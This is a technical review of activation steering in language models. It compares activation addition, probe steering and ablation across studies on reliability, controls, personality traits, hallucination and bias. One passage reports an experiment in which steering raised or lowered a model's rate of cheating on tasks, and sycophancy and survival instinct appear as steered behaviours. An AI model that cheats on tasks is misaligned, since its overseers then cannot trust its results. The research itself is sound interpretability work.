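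Probabilities are also compressed near 0 and 1. If an answer has a probability of 95%, raising its log-odds by 1 brings it to 98.1%, while lowering them by 1 brings it to 87.5%. The fall in probability is more than twice the rise, although the log-odds changed by the same amount. For questions with two possible answers, measuring the difference between the answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, avoids this problem. Tan, Chanin and colleagues used this measure in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024), partly because they expected it to respond more linearly to changes in the activations.

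Written replies have no such simple measure, so the choice of prompts matters more. The support model's engineers could test amplification on prompts that usually get a cool reply and suppression on prompts that usually get a warm one. They could compare the two directly on prompts whose replies usually score near the middle of the scale.

The scale also has to match the behaviour. Hundia and colleagues scored behaviours with a real opposite, such as survival instinct, from −5 to 5, so that a neutral reply would not get the same score as one expressing the opposite. They scored sycophancy and hallucination from 0 to 5 because the lowest possible level is absence. If a model rarely hallucinates, there is therefore little for any method to suppress.

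### How many inputs move the right way

A behaviour can increase on average while weakening on many individual prompts. Tan and colleagues showed this in 2024 for activation addition, using 40 multiple-choice datasets and two chat models, Llama-2-7B and a 14-billion-parameter Qwen. For each question, they measured the logit difference at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a line. A negative slope means that increasing the strength weakens the behaviour on that question. In several datasets, almost half of the questions had negative slopes.

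In the thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) tested 36 of these datasets on Llama-2-7B-chat, estimating each vector from 250 questions and adding it with α = 1 on 500 others. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3 to 50% between datasets. Braun also tried seven ways of building the contrast set, including adding instructions or worked examples, but steering still made the intended answer less likely for 29 to 43% of questions.

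If the effects on individual questions follow a normal distribution, the share of questions that move the wrong way determines how many standard deviations the average effect is above zero. When a third of questions move the wrong way, the average effect is only 0.43 standard deviations above zero. A share of 3% corresponds to 1.9 standard deviations, and a share of 50% to an average effect of zero.

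Braun found two measures that predict reliability from the contrast set alone. One is directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between Δμ and the activation differences of the individual pairs. When these differences point in similar directions, one fixed vector can reasonably replace each of them. The other is the discriminability index d′, the number of standard deviations between the class means along Δμ. In the toy model with Δμ = (4, 1), d′ was 0.42. Datasets with higher values on either measure had larger average effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

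This need not conflict with Bas and Novak's negative result for the distance between the classes, because d′ is that distance divided by the scatter. The two studies also used different models and behaviours.

Hundia and colleagues found d′ useful for choosing a layer. On multiple-choice questions, trying only the three layers with the highest d′ gave a median of 97% of the improvement from trying all 22. For written replies, the figure was 90 to 100%, depending on which tokens they used to estimate the vector.

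They also tested whether they could use geometry to tell which individual replies had been steered successfully. They ran the unedited model on each steered reply and checked which side of the midpoint between the class means the reply's activation fell on. For three behaviours with a d′ of about 5 to 10, the result matched the multiple-choice answer almost perfectly. For sycophancy and survival instinct, with a d′ of 1.7 to 2.5, the test was close to guessing. Results for written replies were inconsistent, so the engineers would still have to score the replies themselves.

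One cause of backward effects may be the model's existing preference between answers. In experiments with Gemma-3-4B, *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) added a vector built to favour correct answers. The vector instead favoured whichever answer the model already gave more probability, even when that answer was wrong. On a test where the model is usually right, such a vector would show a positive average effect while reinforcing the model's mistakes. Reporting results separately for questions that the unedited model gets right and wrong would reveal this.

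Researchers testing steering in both directions should therefore report how many prompts respond correctly to both signs, as well as the two averages. If the behaviour increases on 80% of prompts with positive steering and decreases on 80% with negative steering, the share of prompts that respond correctly to both could be from 60% to 80%.

Reliability also depends on the surrounding prompt. When Tan and colleagues added system and user instructions that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour, steering usually still worked but was weaker on average. It transferred better when the unedited model behaved similarly with the old and new prompts. This is inconvenient because people usually steer a model to make it do something it doesn't already do.

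### Why suppression needs a random control

Damaging a model can be enough to make a behaviour less common, so a fall in the behaviour is weaker evidence that a direction controls it than a rise is. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) tried to replace one factual answer with another in Gemma-2-2B, such as making the model name the capital of Minnesota when the prompt asked about a city in Indiana. They edited features, which are units from a separately trained network that breaks the model's computation into smaller parts. Each edit turned down features labelled with the original fact and turned up features labelled with the new one. For comparison, they applied the same edit to the same number of random features in each layer.

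| Subject | Labelled edit: original answer suppressed | Random edit: original answer suppressed | Labelled edit: intended answer appeared | Random edit: intended answer appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State capitals | 92.8% | 83.4% | 31.4% | 4.6% |
| Books | 64.4% | 88.1% | 6.7% | 0.0% |
| Products | 64.4% | 87.4% | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Paintings | 37.8% | 74.4% | 4.4% | 0.0% |

In three of the four subjects, the random edits suppressed the original answer more often than the labelled ones did. Only the appearance of the intended answer showed that the labels mattered. These edits change many features at once and turn some of them up strongly, so they probably disturb the model more than a single ablation would. The percentages don't apply to steering along one direction, but general disruption can suppress a behaviour there too. If the support model's friendliness score falls, the engineers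 should check that a random edit with the same side effect lowers it less, and that the replies are still coherent answers in a less friendly tone.

Random directions can also shift a behaviour consistently one way. Luo and colleagues steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy, scoring the effect as a difference in logits. They matched all directions for side effects on neutral text. The real vector raised the score by 4.23 and its negative lowered it by 3.90, but 320 random directions also raised it, by 1.12 on average. The two effects are therefore nearly equal in size when compared with the unedited model, but +3.11 and −5.02 when compared with the average random direction. The first comparison shows what a user would experience, and the second shows how much of the effect depends on the direction.

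Shuffling the labels of the contrast set does not give a neutral control either. Luo and colleagues randomly reversed the activation differences of individual pairs before averaging them, and a quarter of the resulting vectors still had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with the real one. The pairs differ mostly along a few shared directions, so the average stays along those directions even when some pairs are reversed. This may also explain why Raj's vectors beat shuffled-label controls less often than they beat random directions.

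A vector that beats every random control may still change a different behaviour from the intended one. To check this, Luo and colleagues wrote two prompts for each of 64 facts, one in which the user states a wrong answer and one in which the user states the correct answer. Reducing sycophancy should improve the model's answers to the first prompt without making its answers to the second worse. They tested two models with two measures each. Steering raised the score for the correct answer in all four combinations when the user was wrong, but lowered it in three of them when the user was right. The vector had apparently made the model more likely to contradict the user, whether or not the user was right.

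Qwen choosing between fixed answers was the only combination that passed. But in written replies rated by people, DeepSeek's rate of correct answers rose by 17 percentage points when the user was wrong and did not fall when the user was right, while Qwen's rose by only 2 points, which could be chance.

### Sufficiency and necessity

Adding a direction tests whether it is sufficient for a behaviour, meaning that the behaviour appears in replies that would otherwise lack it. Removing the direction tests whether it is necessary, meaning that the behaviour disappears from replies that would otherwise show it. A direction can be sufficient without being necessary, or necessary without being sufficient, so passing one test is little evidence that it would pass the other.

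The engineers need prompts that normally get a cool reply to test sufficiency for friendliness, and prompts that normally get a warm reply to test necessity. Ablation is the more direct test of necessity. If a coordinate of zero doesn't correspond to an absence of friendliness, they can use affine ablation instead. Negative steering doesn't test necessity, because a strong enough push toward hostility can overpower friendliness that the model produces in some other way.

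Researchers usually validate a probe by testing whether it detects a behaviour and can steer it. A 2026 forum post proposes adding an ablation check. In one of its experiments, on sycophancy in Llama-3, a mean difference direction and a logistic regression probe both passed the two usual tests. Projecting out the mean difference direction reduced sycophancy, but projecting out the logistic regression probe had no detectable effect.

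The proposed check computes the mean difference twice, once as usual and once after removing the direction with the most scatter within the classes. It uses the ordinary version if the cosine similarity between the two is at least 0.80, and the second version otherwise. It then projects the chosen direction out at every token and calculates a 95% confidence interval for the change in how often the behaviour occurs. The direction counts as usable if the interval lies entirely on the expected side of zero; otherwise the check raises an alarm. Across 22 cases from four model families and two behaviours, it found 17 usable directions and raised 5 alarms.

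The author chose the threshold of 0.80 using the same data, so these counts don't show how well the check would work on new models. The check also accepts any clear reduction, so an ablation that lowered sycophancy from 80% to 70% of replies could pass, although most of the behaviour would remain. That result would show that the direction contributes to sycophancy, but not that sycophancy requires it.

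### When steering follows the answer letter

Multiple-choice tests are easy to score, but a vector estimated from them may encode the answer letter instead of the behaviour. Gao and colleagues tested this with NormBank, a dataset that classifies behaviour in a given setting as taboo, normal or expected. They estimated vectors with A standing for taboo, B for normal and C for expected, then reassigned the letters without changing the vectors. If A now stands for expected, B for taboo and C for normal, a vector pointing from "taboo" to "expected" should favour A over B. A vector pointing from A to C would still favour C over A.

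With the original letters, where the two explanations predict the same result, steering raised the intended answer's margin by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. With the new letters in this example, steering still raised the margin for the old letters by 3.00 but lowered the margin for the intended meaning by 0.33. Across all five reassignments, the effect on the old letters ranged from 3.00 to 4.13 and the effect on the meaning from −0.97 to 2.18. Shih and colleagues saw something similar with their task vectors when they changed the answer labels. The unedited models followed the new labels, but part of the steering effect stayed with the old ones.

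The problem varies by model and dataset. In a fuller test that also changed the symbols and the order of the options, Qwen followed the meaning more than the letters, while Llama, Mistral and Gemma followed the letters more. On another dataset, about whether everyday actions are good or bad, the four models taken together followed the meaning. The layer may explain part of this variation. On NormBank, the letters dominated at about three quarters of the models' depth but not at half depth, and for three of the four models, the second dataset's vectors came from around half depth.

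Randomising the letters in the contrast set is sensible but not sufficient. Tan and colleagues did this and still found vectors that worked better when the intended answer was A in some datasets and B in others. *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) suggests removing the part of the vector that acts directly on the output tokens. Recording activations before the answer options appear in the prompt may also help. This cut the effect on the old letters by 98% in Gao and colleagues' experiment, but that doesn't show that the new vector tracks the meaning.

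Letter-following is a particular danger in a test of bidirectional control because it can produce a symmetrical result. If positive steering makes the model favour the letter C and negative steering makes it favour A, the vector can appear to control the behaviour when it only changes the choice of letter. The engineers should therefore keep the vector fixed, reassign the letters to different answers and repeat both halves of the sweep.

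Researchers should test written replies as well as multiple-choice answers, since steering can move the two in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues reproduced the sycophancy vectors published by Panickssery and colleagues in two Llama-2 models. Positive steering lowered the margin for the sycophantic option by 0.48 on multiple-choice questions, but raised the sycophancy of written replies by 1.11 points on a scale from 0 to 10.

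## Results of direct comparisons between the methods

Few studies have run all three methods on the same behaviours in the same models. Sheta presented one such comparison at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026. Only activation addition reliably raised and lowered all of the Big Five traits in small Llama models. Agreeableness and extraversion responded most reliably, while neuroticism was hard to steer in either direction. *The Steerable Self*, a second abstract of the work, reports that activation addition raised a judge model's average scores by about 25% at the best layer.

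The two abstracts differ on how poorly probe steering and directional ablation performed. *The Steerable Self* reports that neither produced reliable shifts. *Not Neurotic Enough!* reports that they achieved partial control at best, which could mean that ablation lowered some traits enough to be useful. One abstract also mentions a geometric direction shared by the methods, while the other mentions only shared peak layers. The claim about peak layers is much weaker, because two vectors pointing in quite different directions can both work best at layer 10.

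Neither abstract gives the formulas, the layers, the steering strengths or the number of replies. The 25% gain is also ambiguous. On a scale from 1 to 5, a trait that starts at 3 would reach 3.75 if the gain is a quarter of the original score, and 4 if it is a quarter of the scale's range.

### What the formulas already predict

Ablation has no sign to reverse, so it was bound to fail Sheta's test, which required moving each trait in both directions. Testing whether ablation can suppress a trait would be more informative, as would testing affine ablation.

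The algebra doesn't explain why ablation also failed to shift traits reliably in one direction, as *The Steerable Self* reports. It doesn't explain the result for probe steering either. Probe steering has a sign and a strength, just as activation addition does, so its result is puzzling if all three methods shared a direction. For example, if the probe's weights w were exactly 2Δμ, adding 3w would be the same edit as adding 6Δμ, and a wide enough sweep of strengths would give both methods the same results. So either the two vectors pointed in different directions, or the strengths tested for one method did not cover the useful range of the other. The first possibility fits the claim about peak layers but not the claim about a shared direction.

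Model size is another reason for caution, because a failure in a few small models may be weak evidence about a method in general. In a larger study of personality steering, described next, the smallest Gemma model, with 1 billion parameters, gave a usable result for only one of ten combinations of trait and direction, although Llama models of similar size responded well.

### Probes and mean differences in fourteen models

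Blas, Jia and Ferrara (2026), in *Psychological Steering of Large Language Models*, compared activation addition with probe steering on the Big Five personality traits in 14 chat models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They did not test ablation. For each trait, they generated 500 short first-person statements expressing it and 500 expressing its opposite. They then recorded activations both when the model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a statement described it and when the model gave the statement itself as its reply to "Tell me about yourself".

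Probes trained on the yes-or-no activations classified held-out examples perfectly in every case, but probes trained on the spoken statements did so in only 0.6% of cases. Blas and colleagues therefore built their probe vectors from the yes-or-no activations alone, though they computed mean differences from both kinds of activations.

The researchers tested each vector at every layer, raising the strength in whole steps until the text stopped being fluent. They measured the traits with a 120-item multiple-choice questionnaire and with written replies to short scenarios. A vector won a test if it moved a trait further in the intended direction than any other vector. Ties counted as wins for every tied vector, so a column can add up to more than 100%.

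| Vector | Source of activations | Wins on the questionnaire | Wins on written replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probes trained to use few entries (two versions) | Yes-or-no answers | 19.1% and 19.6% | 0.7% and 0.5% |
| Probes with a penalty on squared weights (two versions) | Yes-or-no answers | 27.0% and 27.7% | 2.0% and 2.1% |
| Mean difference | Yes-or-no answers | 28.6% | 1.2% |
| Mean difference | Spoken statements | 47.3% | 89.5% |

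Activation addition's large lead came from the text used to compute the winning vector, since a mean difference computed from the same activations as the probes won no more often than they did. Blas and colleagues credit both the text and the use of class means, but these figures support only the first explanation. A vector estimated from "Yes" and "No" may largely encode agreement, which helps little when the model has to describe what it would do at a party.

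The study chose which activations to train its probes on by classification accuracy, which is a poor guide to how well a probe steers. A probe trained on the spoken statements would have been a less accurate detector but might have been a better steering vector. The study did not test one for steering.

An unedited Qwen model with 1.7 billion parameters scored about 3.7 out of 5 for conscientiousness on written replies.

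| Vector | Highest score | Layer and strength | Lowest score | Layer and strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, squared-weight penalty, no constant | 4.1 | Layer 27, 59 | 2.2 | Layer 8, 2 |
| Mean difference, yes-or-no answers | 4.1 | Layer 27, 60 | 2.7 | Layer 7, 2 |
| Mean difference, spoken statements | 5.0 | Layer 14, 9 | 1.4 | Layer 13, 9 |

Here the probe moved the trait both ways, though less far. It needed a late layer and a large strength to raise conscientiousness, and an early layer and a small strength to lower it. In a study that used one layer for both directions, the probe could have appeared to work in only one of them. The same goes for the mean difference from yes-or-no answers. Only the best-performing vector did well in both directions at neighbouring layers and at the same strength. If Sheta's probe behaved like the one in this table, one would expect to see "partial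 control".

The strengths are also large compared with natural activations. Each mean-difference vector is half as long as the distance between the class means, so a strength of 9 moves the activation by 4.5 times that distance. Raj's capability budgets came with a limit of twice that distance. Blas and colleagues stopped each sweep when fluency fell, but did not test how the edits affected the model's knowledge or reasoning.

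The scoring in the sweeps favoured the winner. A small classifier graded the written replies, and the researchers had trained it on the same statements that produced the vectors. It gives higher scores to replies that sound like those statements, and a vector computed from the model reciting them should produce such replies. On the questionnaire, which doesn't use the classifier, the same vector won 47.3% of the tests against 28.6% for the runner-up, a clear lead but far smaller than in the sweeps.

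A later check shows roughly how generous the classifier was. Blas and colleagues generated replies again at the best settings and had GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, grade them. Averaged over the five traits, the distance between the raised and the lowered score changed as follows in the three Llama models:

| Model | Distance according to the classifier | Distance according to GPT-5.1 | Distance with a personality prompt, according to GPT-5.1 |
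|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 3.1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Llama, 3 billion parameters | 3.1 | 2.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama, 8 billion parameters | 3.6 | 3.1 | 2.7 |

The largest possible distance is 4. The classifier overstated the effect by about half a point, but even the stricter judge's scores differed greatly between steering up and steering down. This supports Sheta's main finding, that activation addition can control personality in both directions in small Llama models. Activation addition also beat a detailed written description of the desired personality in these three models and in 11 of the 14 overall. Combining the vector and the description worked better than either alone in 13 of the 14.

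The effect also grew roughly linearly with steering strength. In 89% of cases, a straight line explained at least 85% of the variance in the target trait between no steering and the strength the researchers had already found to work best. This is useful for setting an intermediate level, but they did not measure the relationship above that strength.

### Probe steering in other personality studies

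Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) had better results with probes. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, they found that neither probe vectors nor mean differences were consistently better. Blas and colleagues later used a similar procedure, so the gap they found more likely came from the texts and the wider search for steering strengths than from an inherent weakness of probes.

They also found that the range of useful steering strengths can be narrow. When they steered one model toward emotions with a probe, the success rate rose from 38.5% at a strength of 50 to 53.7% at 70, then fell slightly. Between 50 and 70, the coherence of the replies dropped from 3.8 to 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.4 without steering. At 80 it was 1.7. Testing only at 80 would therefore suggest that the probe mostly produces nonsense, and stopping at 50 would make it seem rather weak.

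*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) describes a system that controls the Big Five traits in Llama-3-8B by probe steering. The system scales the probe's weights to length 1 and adds a multiple of them at every token of the reply. GPT-4 judged the results. Probe steering can therefore control personality, even in a Llama model, but its success depends heavily on the probe's training texts, penalty, layer and strength. A mean difference from suitable texts is easier to get right.

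### The trait that resists depends on the study

Sheta's title refers to neuroticism, the trait that responded least. One possible reason is that developers train chat models to be calm and helpful, so their replies may score near the bottom of a neuroticism scale even before steering. That would explain why steering couldn't lower the trait much, but not why it also failed to raise it.

Blas and colleagues' results for the three Llama models suggest a trait that is shifted downwards rather than stuck. The table gives the lowest and highest scores the classifier gave to written replies under activation addition. All lie on the intended side of the unedited model's score, because the researchers discarded settings that moved a trait the wrong way.

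| Trait | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 3 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 2.1 to 5.0 | 1.9 to 5.0 | 1.7 to 5.0 |
| Conscientiousness | 1.7 to 4.9 | 2.1 to 4.9 | 1.2 to 5.0 |
| Extraversion | 1.6 to 4.9 | 1.6 to 5.0 | 1.1 to 5.0 |
| Agreeableness | 1.5 to 4.5 | 1.4 to 4.4 | 1.1 to 4.7 |
| Neuroticism | 1.2 to 4.3 | 1.0 to 4.1 | 1.2 to 4.6 |

Neuroticism never got as high as the other traits, but in the two smaller models it went lower than any of them, and its overall range was about average. The pattern extends beyond Llama. Of the 13 models with usable results, neuroticism had the lowest maximum of the five traits in 12 and the lowest minimum, sometimes tied, in 11. Openness tended to show the opposite pattern, with the highest or tied-highest minimum in nine models. Neuroticism would therefore appear hardest to change in a study that only raised traits, and openness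 often would in one that only lowered them.

Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, found neuroticism among the easiest traits to amplify. They steered an 8-billion-parameter model derived from Llama using a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that expresses each activation as a combination of a few features from a large list, each with its own direction. For each trait, they searched for the best number of features to strengthen and to weaken, and for the size of each push. Their edit therefore adds many directions at once, with up to 25 strengthening features for openness.

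Judges then compared pairs of texts, one steered and one not, and chose the one that expressed more of the trait. A trial consisted of 20 pairs and succeeded if the judge chose the steered text more than 80% of the time, which would almost never happen by guessing.

| Trait | Language model judges | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | 94% | 98% |
| Neuroticism | 92% | 95% |
| Agreeableness | 78% | 58% |
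| Extraversion | 74% | 65% |
| Openness | 50% | 30% |

This is nearly the reverse of Sheta's ranking. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the edits, models and measures all differ, and the pairs test only amplification. Courtis and Hu measured suppression by the similarity between the steered text and reference texts. By that measure, steering down worked well for conscientiousness, extraversion and neuroticism but had little effect on agreeableness. For openness, steering down produced texts more similar to the high-openness references than steering up did. This may reflect a flaw in the measure, since a text can discuss openness without showing any.

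Their search may also explain why neuroticism can seem hard to steer. The combined score for trait expression and preserved ability peaked at a steering strength of about 18 to 20 for neuroticism and 20 for openness, but at about 15 for the other three traits. A study that used one strength for every trait, chosen because it suits extraversion, would steer neuroticism too weakly. It is unclear from Sheta's abstracts whether each trait had its own strength, so this explanation remains a guess.

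*Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation* (Handa, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning, activation steering and prompting with examples in Gemma-2-2B and LLaMA-3-8B. Openness was again the difficult trait. No trait is difficult to change in every study, and a ranking of traits from one study is a weak basis for predicting another model's behaviour.

Steering one trait also tends to change the others. Blas and colleagues correlated the target trait's scores with those of the other four traits as the steering strength increased. The average absolute correlation was 0.4 in an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model and 0.7 in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model. These correlations measure how consistently the other traits changed with the target, not how much they changed. Agreeableness and conscientiousness rose and fell together in 10 of the 13 models, as they tend to in people, but other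 pairs differed from the human pattern.

In *Do Personality Traits Interfere?*, Bhandari, Naseem and Nasim made the five trait directions perpendicular in LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-8B, but steering one trait still shifted the others. Adding one perpendicular direction leaves the coordinates along the others unchanged only at the layer where the edit happens, and later layers can mix them again. The behaviours may also overlap. A reply that is both anxious and rude will score high on neuroticism and low on agreeableness, even if the engineers wanted only one of the two.

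### Directions that read a trait well and steer it poorly

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Michel Frising and Daniel Balcells studied a much larger model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters. They had it fill in a 50-item personality questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters, such as Tony Soprano, and explain every answer in character. They then gave the model these explanations as descriptions of the characters, asked it to answer ten ordinary questions in keeping with each description, and recorded its activations. For each trait, they fitted a linear regression to predict the characters' scores from the activations.

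The resulting directions detected personality well. When the model read adjectives that psychologists associate with the high or low end of a trait, the directions separated the two groups cleanly, especially in the middle and late layers. Regression directions for different traits also had little overlap.

Steering was less dependable. Frising and Balcells gave the model five extraverted and five introverted statements and asked it to choose the five that suited it best. They added each direction at the last token of the prompt, in all layers, at strengths between −0.4 and 0.4. Beyond that range the model wrote gibberish. Directions estimated from the average over the whole prompt worked best, shifting the choices steadily from introverted to extraverted. Those estimated from the average over the model's reply had a more gradual and less reliable effect. Directions estimated from the last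 token did not steer reliably, although they were the ones that had separated the adjectives cleanly.

The regression may be partly responsible. Frising and Balcells averaged the activations of all characters with the same score, then fitted the regression without a penalty on large weights. Ten items rated from 1 to 5 allow only 41 different totals, so each regression had at most 41 data points for fitting thousands of weights. It could therefore have had the same problem as the unpenalised birth-year probe.

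Even the best directions stopped working when the prompt described an extraverted character. The model then chose extraverted statements at every steering strength, including those meant to make it introverted. In open-ended tasks, such as calming a dissatisfied customer, Frising and Balcells saw hardly any change, though they judged this by reading the outputs without scoring them.

They suggest that instructions in natural language may have a stronger effect than edits to the activations. Another plausible cause is where the edit is made. Editing a single token can settle a multiple-choice answer but may have little influence on a long reply. Blas and colleagues varied how often they applied the vector while the model wrote. Editing every token of the reply had the strongest effect in all their models, followed by editing every second token. A support model's system prompt will describe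 a personality and its replies will run to several sentences, so its engineers should test with that system prompt in place and edit the whole reply.

An experiment posted on a forum in 2026 found a similar gap between detecting a behaviour and steering it, in this case for cheating rather than personality. Without steering, the model cheated 26% of the time. Steering with emotion vectors raised the rate to 44% or lowered it to 4%. A probe detected cheating accurately, but subtracting its direction changed the rate little. The probe may have picked up signs that accompany cheating, while the emotion vectors may have changed something that leads to it. The experiment doesn't show that the type of vector caused the difference, because the vectors also represented different concepts. Adding and subtracting the mean difference in activations between cheating and honest attempts would have been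 a closer comparison with the probe.

### Ablation and addition on hallucination and bias

The personality studies mostly favour activation addition, but the results differ in the benchmark by Siu and colleagues. They tried to reduce hallucination and social bias in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and measured how each edit affected all the other behaviours in the benchmark.

Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. If a model already avoids bias on 90% of questions, an increase to 92% counts as 20% effectiveness. Side effects are the typical change, in percentage points, on datasets the edit was not meant to affect. The table gives effectiveness divided by side effects. A negative ratio means the target behaviour got worse on average.

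| Method and place of the edit | Hallucination: Gemma | Hallucination: Llama | Hallucination: Qwen | Bias: Gemma | Bias: Llama | Bias: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directional ablation, all tokens and layers | −0.66 | 0.30 | 0.49 | 5.22 | 5.61 | 6.88 |
| Affine ablation, all tokens, one layer | −0.96 | 0.33 | 1.20 | 2.00 | 4.19 | 2.15 |
| Activation addition, tokens after the instruction, one layer | 0.04 | 0.79 | 0.24 | −0.41 | 4.26 | −0.05 |
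| Addition of the direction with the most variance, all tokens, one layer | −0.79 | 1.76 | 0.58 | 1.77 | 2.13 | 5.31 |
| Addition of a direction from random pairs, all tokens, several layers | −0.31 | 0.20 | 0.92 | 7.05 | 1.42 | 8.37 |

Directional ablation had a better ratio than activation addition on bias in all three models. On hallucination, addition did better in Gemma and Llama, and ablation did better in Qwen. None of the five methods was best in every case. Siu and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on the combination of method, model and behaviour.

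Some effects were small despite high ratios of effectiveness to side effects. For example, an edit with an effectiveness of 14% and side effects of 2 points has a ratio of 7. On bias, every method closed less than 20% of the gap, perhaps because the models already did well. Activation addition made its largest gain in Llama, on invented facts that neither the prompt nor the training data support. It improved accuracy by roughly 50% over the unedited model, as did adding the direction with the most variance. No method had much effect on this type of hallucination in Gemma or Qwen.

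The benchmark and Sheta's study also differ in their criteria. Siu and colleagues use each method only to reduce hallucination and bias, so ablation is not penalised for offering no choice between increasing and reducing a behaviour. Their benchmark is therefore the more relevant test for a company that only wants to reduce a behaviour.

Ablation may also seem better at suppressing bias than it is, because activation addition may have been tested at strengths that were too low. Siu and colleagues scale every direction to length 1 before adding it, so even their highest strength, 3, changes a long activation only slightly. Ablation has no such limit. If activations in Gemma and Qwen are much longer than in Llama, as they often are, activation addition was probably too weak in those two models for a fair comparison.

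The bias results fit this explanation. In Gemma and Qwen, the three adding methods get better as they edit more places, with the ratio rising from −0.41 to 1.77 to 7.05 in Gemma and from −0.05 to 5.31 to 8.37 in Qwen. In Llama the ratio falls, from 4.26 to 2.13 to 1.42, as it would if one layer were already enough and further edits only added side effects. The three methods also use different vectors, so the pattern could have another cause. Testing strengths in proportion to the activation length would settle the question.

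The table's comparison between the two kinds of ablation is cleaner because both use the same mean difference. Affine ablation had the better ratio on hallucination in Qwen (1.20 against 0.49), but plain ablation did better on bias in all three models, which is mildly surprising given how arbitrary its reference value of zero is. However, plain ablation edits every layer and affine ablation edits only one, so the reference value isn't the only difference between them.

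Siu and colleagues also tried applying the edits only to prompts that resemble the target cases, which usually improved the balance between effect and side effects. With this filter, directional ablation cut Gemma's errors by 54.5% on questions whose background text contradicts itself, although the unfiltered version made hallucination worse overall. The filtered version also dropped a limit on how much the edit may change predictions on ordinary prompts, so part of the gain may come from a freer choice of layer. The filter did not help with bias, because the bias questions were too similar to the ordinary prompts used to calibrate it.

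Side effects varied as much as intended effects. Scores on reasoning tests changed by less than 2 points on average. Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and steering customers toward particular brands, were affected most, with a worst-case drop of 76%. Two methods that reduce the same fault can also have different side effects. In Llama, adding the direction with the most variance and activation addition both reduced invented facts, but the first made the model more faithful to the text in the prompt and the second made it less so. Edits meant to reduce hallucination also changed the models' political answers, moving Gemma to the left and Llama to the right.

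## Why adding a direction can work when removing it fails, and the reverse

Comparisons of addition and ablation disagree partly because of mismatched vectors, strengths and layers. But one edit can work while the other fails even when engineers set both up sensibly. Adding the friendliness vector might make cool replies warmer, while ablating it leaves warm replies as warm as before. Or ablation might make warm replies cooler, while addition has no effect on cool ones. The outcome depends on how the model produces the behaviour.

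### Either route, or both at once

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the two patterns as logic gates. Activation patching copies activations from one run of a model into another. If either of two components can produce a behaviour (an OR gate), restoring one brings the behaviour back, but breaking one has no effect because the other still works. If the behaviour needs both (an AND gate), breaking either stops it, and restoring only one does nothing.

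The same reasoning applies to directions. Suppose the support model writes warmly when its activations represent cheerfulness, sympathy or both, each along its own direction. A typical warm reply has a coordinate of 4 along each direction, and a typical cool reply has a coordinate of 0 along each. The later layers add the two coordinates, and the model writes warmly if the total reaches a threshold. The engineers built their contrast set from cheerful small talk, so their vector covers only cheerfulness.

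| Edit along the cheerfulness direction | Total after the edit | Result with a threshold of 3 | Result with a threshold of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add 4 to a cool reply | 4 | Warm | Cool |
| Ablate in a warm reply | 4 | Warm | Cool |
| Add 8 to a cool reply | 8 | Warm | Warm |

With a threshold of 3, addition works and ablation fails. Raising the threshold to 6 reverses both results if addition stays at its natural strength. Doubling that strength gets addition past the higher threshold too, but ablation has no strength to adjust, so testing a wide range of α favours addition. Success at several times the natural gap is therefore weak evidence that the model normally uses this direction. In a strict AND gate, where each coordinate has to reach its own threshold, even a very large push along one direction would fail.

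### Several directions that each suffice

It is hard to say how common redundant directions are, because a successful addition doesn't show whether other directions could produce the same behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) makes the same point about patching experiments in general. A changed output shows that an edit can control a behaviour, but other pathways may control it equally well.

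*On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) gives a reason to expect many vectors to have the same effect as a given steering vector. Adding a small steering vector v to an activation changes the model's output by approximately Jv, where the matrix J describes how the output responds to each entry of the activation. If n is a direction that has no effect on the later layers, then Jn = 0, and adding v plus any multiple of n has the same effect as adding v, so there are infinitely many such vectors.

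One study compared two steering vectors, the mean difference and the direction of greatest variance, for formality, politeness, sentiment, truthfulness and agreeableness in a Llama and a Qwen model. The cosine similarity between the two vectors ranged from −0.54 to 0.32, yet classifiers scored the steered replies at most about 0.25 standard deviations apart. But the tests compared one steered reply with another, so two vectors that both had very little effect would also look equivalent. That may have happened with sentiment in Llama, where the vectors pointed in partly opposite directions and still gave similar scores.

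Two vectors that are interchangeable for addition can behave quite differently in ablation. Let v and n be perpendicular unit vectors, and let a and b be an activation's coordinates along them. The later layers read only a. Scaled to length 1, v + n becomes (v + n)/√2, and projecting that out changes the coordinate along v from a to

a − (a + b)/2 = (a − b)/2.

If a = 6, half of the friendliness signal survives when b = 0, and all of it survives when b = −6. Ablation can therefore fail even when there is no second route to the behaviour, because the vector contains a component that the model does not use.

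The exact mean difference of the edited replies doesn't have this problem on average, because projecting it out makes the class means equal. The extra component must come from another source, such as a probe's weights, the noise of a small contrast set, or contrast texts that differ from the replies the engineers want to change. The vector built from cheerful small talk shows such a mismatch, though it is missing a component rather than having an extra one.

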